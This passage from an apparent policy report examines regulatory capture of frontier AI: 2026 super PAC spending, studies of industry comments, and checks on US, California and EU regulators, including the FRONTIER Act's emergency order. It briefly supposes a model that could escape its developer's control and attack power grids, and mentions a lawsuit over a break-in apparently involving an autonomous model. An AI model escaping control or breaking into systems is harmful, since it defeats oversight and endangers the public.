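Readers cannot see what the contributors left out. A contributor who hopes to work for a developer might sincerely recommend more evaluation and still avoid proposing a ban. To check for this, a researcher would need to know when each person began talking to their new employer and how the drafts changed afterwards.

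Chen's move also benefited the state by giving it an employee who knows the law in detail. An agency that refused to hire anyone connected with developers or their funders would have few experts to choose from, so it would rely even more on what the companies told it.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The third accusation is that investors and developers use elections to stop legislators from passing rules at all. The main organization involved is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that the network started in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that it aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation.

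Public First, the rival network, supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress founded it, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First, so developers and their investors have put large sums into both sides.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts political spending by AI developers, executives and investors at more than $180 million before the midterms. That figure reflects the industry's interest in the elections, but it combines donors with opposing goals. Meta has run its own committees, which focus on state legislatures.

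| Money | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's initial funding | $100 million | August 2025 |
| Anthropic's donation to Public First | $20 million | February 2026 |
| Meta's committees, as reported by the *New York Times* | $65 million | February 2026 |
| Primary spending by Leading the Future and Public First | $50.7 million | 2026 primaries |
| Part of that spent on the Bores race | $21.3 million | Primary in June 2026 |
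| Leading the Future's general election spending | $7.4 million | To 26 October 2026 |
| Meta's federal lobbying | About $26 million | 2025 |
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI and by Anthropic | About $3 million each | 2025 |

The figures for the two networks' primary and general election spending come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which analyzes election filings. The lobbying figures come from the companies' disclosures to Congress and cover every subject they lobbied on, which in Meta's case includes much besides AI.

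More than 40% of the two networks' primary spending went to one congressional race in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination and lost to Micah Lasher. The $21.3 million includes money spent both for and against Bores. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had mostly raised the profile of AI as an issue.

Some of the money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's findings, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog has alleged this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. It has said elsewhere that it wants one national framework for AI instead of differing state laws, and that it does not oppose all regulation.

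The general election went badly for the industry's committees. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side supported by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the vote. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides of those races and $28.3 million on the winning sides. Their biggest AI bet of the general election lost in South Carolina, and Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The committees also backed many winners, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) notes that most of these were in races they were always going to win.

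White's totals combine two industries, so they are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash, so it had largely chosen not to spend on those races.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff there were no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

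The network announced its aims, so its intent is easy to prove, but there is no evidence yet that it has changed policy. New York passed the RAISE Act before the spending on the Bores race, Illinois passed SB 315 during the campaign, and Congress now looks less likely to override state laws than it did in June. However, a committee can influence legislators without winning many elections. A member of Congress who watched the Bores race might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and nobody would know. Campaign Legal Center says the AI donors are copying the methods of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily in 2024 and got a stablecoin law it wanted the next year. Nobody knows how many votes for that law came from fear of the industry's money rather than agreement with the industry.

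### What researchers have measured

There is still little research on the capture of AI policy. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a study published in 2024, before any US frontier law had taken effect. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the influence of companies over academic research, and nine the control of information. The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Researchers can use interviews like these to learn how influence might work, but not how often it succeeds, and another 17 experts might have answered differently.

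In a theoretical paper from 2025, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf examines the reasons to expect capture in AI safety regulation and concludes that the risk is serious. In another, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use technical claims about safety to move oversight towards voluntary standards that suit them. SB 53 fits their description fairly well because it lets developers write their own frameworks, although legislators also had an honest reason to allow this.

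*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements. It tests the theory of "information capture", in which companies overwhelm a regulator with technical material that nobody else can match. If this happens through public comments, businesses should supply more evidence than other commenters.

The researchers collected 40 requests for comment on AI from ten federal agencies. Of the 13,698 comments they started with, they kept 2,664 after removing short submissions, duplicates and mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. When they checked its output against 101 documents they had labelled by hand, about four-fifths of the citations it extracted were correct.

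Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

Businesses were also no more likely than others to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters (13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations) accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, made up 64% of businesses' self-citations, compared with 38.5% of universities'.

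Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. Their conclusion is fair, but the study counts citations, and a developer's main advantage is its unpublished knowledge. A company might claim, without citing a source, that a proposed test would take six months and reveal nothing useful, and the agency may have no way to check. Trade associations also speak for businesses, and they cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, so part of the industry's evidence may come from them rather than from the companies themselves.

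The study also examines what commenters supplied, not what the agencies did with it. Other research on that question is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have more influence than other commenters on final federal rules. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. No study of public comments can cover private meetings, lobbying in Congress or phone calls from the White House.

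### What would settle the question

The evidence so far is about attempts to influence legislation, and the best-documented attempts had mixed results. It doesn't show that any agency enforcing a frontier AI law has been captured. Most of these agencies have existed or held their powers for less than a year, and the early signs suggest they haven't been captured. California has sued OpenAI, and the European Commission has sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic.

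Enforcement records would be the most useful evidence of capture. Suppose an agency opened a case after 40% of complaints against developers that had never hired its staff, but after only 20% of complaints against those that had. The gap could be a sign of capture, or the developers that hire former officials might be more careful. It would be better to compare how often the agency opened cases against the same developer before and after the developer first hired a former official. With so few developers, a researcher might need ten years of cases to be confident of the answer.

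Comparing draft rules with what companies submitted would be a faster way to check the rules themselves for capture. New York's new office will soon write regulations under the RAISE Act. If it published each draft along with everything companies had sent it, outsiders could see which sentences came from a developer and whether the office had its own reason for accepting them. They could check the funders' influence in the same way, by comparing what grantees recommend with what officials adopt and what independent experts think.

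The best test of whether election spending sways legislators would compare those the committees threatened with similar ones they left alone. If the threatened group stopped sponsoring AI bills after the Bores race and the others did not, fear would be a better explanation than a change of mind. The new Congress that meets in January will provide the first data.

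## What checks exist on the agencies, and whether they work

An agency can do too much or too little. Suppose the Commerce Secretary blocks a harmless model because its developer has criticised the president. The developer finds out at once, loses money every day and can afford to sue. Now suppose the Secretary ignores a warning about a dangerous model because its developer is a political ally. The people at risk probably never hear about the warning, and they have no loss to sue over until the model hurts somebody.

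Most legal checks on American agencies depend on someone complaining, so they work better when an agency treats a company unfairly than when it overlooks a danger inside a laboratory that outsiders can't see. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that Congress prefers to wait for complaints instead of regularly inspecting an agency's work, partly because waiting takes fewer resources.

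### The main federal checks

| Check | Who can start it | How long it takes | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice-and-comment rulemaking | The agency; anyone may petition for a rule | Often years | The text of a binding rule |
| Judicial review | Someone whom the decision injures | Months to years | Cancels a rule or order, or sends it back to the agency |
| Congressional Review Act | Any member of Congress | Usually weeks or months after a rule is issued | Cancels a new rule, normally with the president's signature |
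| Budget | Congress | Every year | The agency's staff and what it may spend money on |
| Inspector general | The inspector, often after a tip | Often a year or so | Nothing directly; makes recommendations |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | A congressional committee or a statute | Often a year or so | Nothing directly; makes recommendations |
| Removal | The president | Immediately | Who runs the agency |

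In notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and must consider them before it issues the final version. The GAO examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average. Agencies often cite comments without changing the rule, and research that Tran and colleagues describe suggests that they do so to build a record that will hold up in court. A company that sends a detailed objection can therefore usually expect an answer. But an agency doesn't have to invite comments when it decides not to inspect a laboratory.

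The Supreme Court gave judges more power over agencies in 2024, when it told them in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. Until then, judges normally accepted an agency's reasonable reading. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary block a model that presents a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. If the Secretary thinks "impending" means within a year and a judge thinks it means within weeks, the judge's reading prevails. Judges would still tend to defer to the Secretary on technical facts, such as whether the model can attack a power grid.

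*Loper Bright* can also help people who want stricter regulation, because courts no longer defer to an agency that reads its own duties too narrowly. Courts can also stop an agency from dropping a rule without a good reason, though this protection applies only once the agency has made the rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the Reagan administration had acted arbitrarily when it cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts.

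Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a new rule by a simple majority in each house if the president agrees, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule without a new law. Congress used this power once before 2017 and 16 times in 2017 and 2018. It has no similar shortcut for making an agency write a rule. Congress can give an agency more money to hire evaluators, but a reluctant Secretary could ignore what they find.

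Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) are better at examining inaction, since they can ask why an official did nothing, but they depend on others to act on their findings. The GAO works for Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head. Inspectors general work inside the departments they examine, and in January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice and reasons that the law requires. A federal judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

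### Who can fire the regulator

The president could replace a Commerce Secretary as quickly for ignoring a dangerous model as for blocking a harmless one. Replacing the Secretary is the fastest remedy for inaction, but it doesn't help if the president caused the inaction.

Congress used to protect some regulators by letting the president remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty. The U.S. Supreme Court ended most of that protection on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because her service did not fit the administration's priorities. The Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC members. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters.

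The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, it ruled narrowly that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve official argue her case when Trump fired her, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026). An AI regulator probably could not qualify for such an exception, because it would write binding rules, investigate companies and take them to court, and the Court treated all of these as executive power when the FTC did them.

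Congress therefore cannot both give a commission the power to block dangerous models and stop the president from firing its members over policy. It might still be able to protect the members of a body that only studies models and publishes its findings, because the Court did not rule out protection for offices that exercise no executive power. The ruling does not apply to state attorneys general.

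The change also affects federal scientists who warn of a danger. If they are fired for it, they can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the ABA Journal notes that the Court had already let Trump dismiss a member of that board.

### An emergency order from warning to court

The FRONTIER Act's emergency order is the most carefully limited blocking power in the American proposals. Suppose a licensed verifier decides on 1 March that an unreleased model could escape its developer's control and attack power grids. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the case could proceed as follows.

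| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Deadline for the verifier to warn the Secretary |
| 6 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order on the developer |
| 9 March | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 16 March | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 15 April | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 18 April | The Secretary issues a final order |
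| 20 April | The provisional order would have lapsed, after 45 days |
| 17 July | The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it |

Before issuing the provisional order, the Secretary has to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order can cover all uses of the model or only some, such as internet access. It must specify what the developer may not do, when the developer must comply and what would end the order. By default, it also covers modified copies of the model, so the developer can't avoid it by training the model a little more.

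At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The developer does not have to prove its model safe. However, the Secretary chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision, so the first independent review happens in court.

To issue the final order, the Secretary needs a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with the facts and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for testing such a risk, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. The Secretary must publish the final order, with redactions. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts at that time, but the number of renewals is unlimited. The developer can at any time ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

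The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge can cancel an order that is arbitrary or breaks the law, and either side can appeal.

Breaking an order would cost a developer up to $10 million a day for each violation, which one as rich as Anthropic could pay for a while. The Attorney General could also get a court injunction, and a wilful violator could face ten years in prison. These penalties would be harder for the developer to ignore.

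These limits protect developers fairly well. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. Still, the developer in the example waits 43 days before a judge can consider whether the evidence was good enough. If its model would have earned $50 million a week, the wait costs it about $300 million in revenue. The bill lets courts hear a case sooner only if it claims that the section itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, so a developer that thought a particular order punished it for its politics might have to wait.

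Officials could also try to avoid the limits. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes the section as the only way anyone in the federal government may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army, could still use export controls.

### If the Secretary does nothing

Under the bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to. The bill sets no deadline for answering a verifier's warning and does not require the Secretary to explain a refusal. The Secretary must report to Congress twice a year on orders, hearings and lawsuits, but the reports need not include warnings that led to no order.

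The public might not hear of the warning either. Developers would have to publish the verifiers' regular reports, with redactions, but not the extra reports that verifiers write when something changes between regular ones. The bill also exempts verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests to the Commerce Department. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the extra reports and the verifiers' referrals. They could sue a developer that had broken the Act or a general state law, but they could not issue an emergency order themselves.

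Suppose a newspaper reveals the warning, and a nurse whose hospital depends on the power grid wants the model stopped. The nurse can write to the Secretary and to members of Congress, but a lawsuit to make the Secretary issue an order would almost certainly fail. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in executions. The Supreme Court held that judges normally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In 2004 it added that a court can compel only a specific action that the law requires, which excludes actions the law says an agency "may" take. The nurse would also have to show a personal and imminent injury, which is difficult when the danger threatens a whole region equally.

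If the model later causes a blackout that injures the nurse, the nurse can sue the developer but probably not the government, because federal law protects the government from claims over officials' discretionary decisions. The Securities and Exchange Commission's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about the fraudster Bernard Madoff's business over 16 years and never investigated it properly. Courts nonetheless dismissed investors' claims against the government.

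Citizens have more power when a statute sets a firm duty. The FRONTIER Act says the Under Secretary "shall" write the main rules within 180 days, so a group with a sufficient injury could ask a court to enforce a missed deadline. Congress could treat verifiers' warnings the same way by requiring the Secretary to answer each referral within 14 days, with reasons for any refusal, and letting citizens sue if the Secretary doesn't answer. The Clean Air Act already lets citizens sue the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to perform a required duty.

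The Secretary's answer might still be bad, and some suits would waste officials' time. But there should be few suits, because only a licensed verifier's referral would start the 14 days. Judges would decide whether the Secretary had answered, which is much easier than deciding whether a model is dangerous.

### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had evidence that the Boeing 737 MAX was dangerous, and the power to ground it, before its second fatal crash. American law lets the FAA delegate many safety checks to a manufacturer's own employees. The FAA's acting head said in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A few dozen FAA officials supervised about 1,500 people at Boeing who did such checks. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

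Boeing had added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and key FAA officials didn't understand how powerful it had become. In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to a failure, and it let the plane keep flying while Boeing changed the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

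China grounded the plane the next day, the EU the day after that, and the United States on 13 March. In 2011 and 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general had criticised the FAA's oversight of the work it delegates to companies, but those reports had not led to enough change. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who do delegated checks and banned companies from interfering with them.

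The FRONTIER Act avoids one of the mistakes in this case, because its verifiers would work for separate organisations and a developer's managers could not hold back their reports. But the FAA made a different mistake in December 2018, when it chose to wait even though its own analysis showed a serious risk, and the Act would leave the Secretary just as free to wait.

### A yearly review of the verifiers

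The bill requires the GAO to review the market for verifiers every year. The GAO would count the licensed verifiers and examine whether they have enough capacity, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are of the AI industry. It would also send two congressional committees its recommendations for changes.

The GAO's review is a useful check because the GAO has no clients among the developers and can begin without a complaint. But the first report would come too early, since it is due a year after the bill becomes law, before existing developers would have to hire a verifier. It might therefore describe a market with almost no customers.

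The review is also narrow. The GAO could find that every verifier was independent without checking whether any of them had judged a model correctly, and it would not have to examine what the Secretary did with their warnings. Congress could fill much of this gap by also asking each year how many warnings the Secretary received and how long the Secretary took to answer each one.

### Confidential reports in California

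According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the state's Public Records Act: incident reports, whistleblowers' reports to the attorney general and developers' assessments of risk from internal use. The state must produce anonymised yearly summaries instead.

There are good reasons for secrecy. A report may describe a security flaw that the developer has not fixed, and companies will probably say more if their competitors can't read it. But secrecy also protects the agency from scrutiny. If the first summary shows that developers reported three incidents, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials followed up on them.

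Aviation has a better arrangement for sharing incident reports. Since 1976 pilots and mechanics have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names and publishes many of the accounts. Keeping reports anonymous is harder with five frontier developers than with thousands of pilots, because a detailed account might identify the company. California could still publish how many reports it received, how quickly it reviewed each one and how many led to an investigation, none of which would reveal a trade secret.

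Legislators control the agencies' budgets, can hold hearings and can order the State Auditor to examine how the Office of Emergency Services handles reports. According to the committee's analysis, employers in California already may not legally stop staff from telling a public body's inquiry about a violation of law. A developer's employee could use that protection to testify that the company had broken SB 53 and that the state had failed to respond.

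California's courts are also more open to citizens than federal courts. A resident can often ask a judge to order an official to perform a clear public duty, even if the resident has not been personally harmed. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and send its summary to the legislature, so a court could probably order it to do either. A court could not order the attorney general to sue a developer, because the attorney general has discretion over whether to sue.

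### Europe's courts, Parliament and scientific panel

A developer that disagrees with a European Commission decision has about two months to challenge it in the EU's General Court, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A citizen usually can't challenge a decision addressed to a company.

The EU has a procedure for challenging inaction, but it mostly helps governments and institutions. A member state or the European Parliament can formally ask the Commission to act, and can sue if the Commission has not taken a position within two months. The Commission can often end such a case by replying, even with a refusal. The threat of a lawsuit can still push the Commission to act. In October 2021 the Parliament sued the Commission for failing to use a new power to withhold money from countries that weakened the rule of law. The Parliament dropped the case after the Commission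 began proceedings against Hungary in April 2022.

The Parliament can also question commissioners, refuse to approve how the Commission has spent its budget, and dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. No such vote has ever succeeded, and members are very unlikely to remove every commissioner because the Commission failed to act on one AI model. Any EU resident can complain to the European Ombudsman, who can inspect the Commission's files and criticise a delay but can't order the Commission to act.

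The AI Act's scientific panel is better suited to this problem. Its members, up to 60 independent experts, can alert the AI Office as soon as they have reason to suspect a concrete risk at European level, and can ask the Commission to demand information from the developer. A business that builds on someone else's model has a separate right to complain about that model.

The alert gives officials a recorded warning from people whose job is to understand the danger. But the Act provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers in response, and it imposes no deadline and no duty to publish an alert that the Commission sets aside. The panel would be a much stronger check if it could publish a redacted alert after, say, 60 days without a decision.

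### Lawsuits, tips and disclosure rules

Private parties can sue a developer even if every regulator does nothing, but usually only after somebody has suffered harm. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. They rely on California's computer fraud law and argue that a model's autonomy is no defence for its developer.

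Several enforcers give more protection before that point, as the grounding of the MAX showed, unless they all rely on the developer's own account.

Employees can supply a different account. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed about 17% of them and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Employees exposed a larger share in health care, where a whistleblower can receive part of the money the government recovers. Neither SB 53 nor the July FRONTIER bill offers such a reward.

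European law lets whistleblowers go public if an agency ignores their reports. Its whistleblower rules have covered the AI Act since August 2026, and they protect contractors as well as employees. Someone who reports a violation to the authorities and sees no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases, keeps that protection after going public. SB 53 has no equivalent provision. Duball notes that the *New York Times* used internal emails to report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in, so journalists may sometimes be the only people who act on a warning.

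Cooling-off periods are meant to stop officials from going easy on a future employer. Federal law bars many senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year, but they can take a job with a developer the day after they leave and advise it privately. A two-year ban on working for any developer would be much stricter, but an expert who could earn $800,000 a year more at a developer would lose $1.6 million, and many of the people an agency needs would refuse the job. Barring officials from handling matters that involve developers they hope to join would cost them less and deal with most of the problem.

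The FRONTIER Act would make verifiers report where their money comes from, but it doesn't say that those reports would be public. Even public disclosure may not be enough. In experiments by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), advisers who had to reveal a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who kept it secret, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Officials should have a rule, such as requiring a second assessment, for when a verifier reports getting 80% of its income from one developer.

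### The checks that the White House accord avoids

The voluntary accord that six companies signed with Trump in September avoids nearly all of these checks. No agency issued it as a rule, so the public had no draft to comment on and Congress can't cancel it under the Congressional Review Act. It also contains no order that anyone could challenge in court, so a company that felt pressure to do more than it had promised would have little to appeal. Nor does it create a legal duty that a citizen could enforce if a company did too little.

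The president also decides who oversees the accord. Trump said that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The auditors report to each company's own directors, as Mascellino explains. The White House announced the December and January deadlines in a post on X, as Stan reports, and can change them the same way.

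The accord is public, unlike the White House's separate voluntary framework for testing models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House planned to share the details only with selected companies. The framework was finished that month but still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model passed a demanding test or an easy one.

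Congress can still hold hearings on both arrangements and ask the GAO to examine what officials did. A company that publicly and falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might also be liable for deceiving its customers. The FTC normally brings such cases for the federal government, but Duball notes that Trump left the FTC off a list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Since *Slaughter*, the president can also fire FTC commissioners at will. A state attorney general could bring the case without asking the White House.
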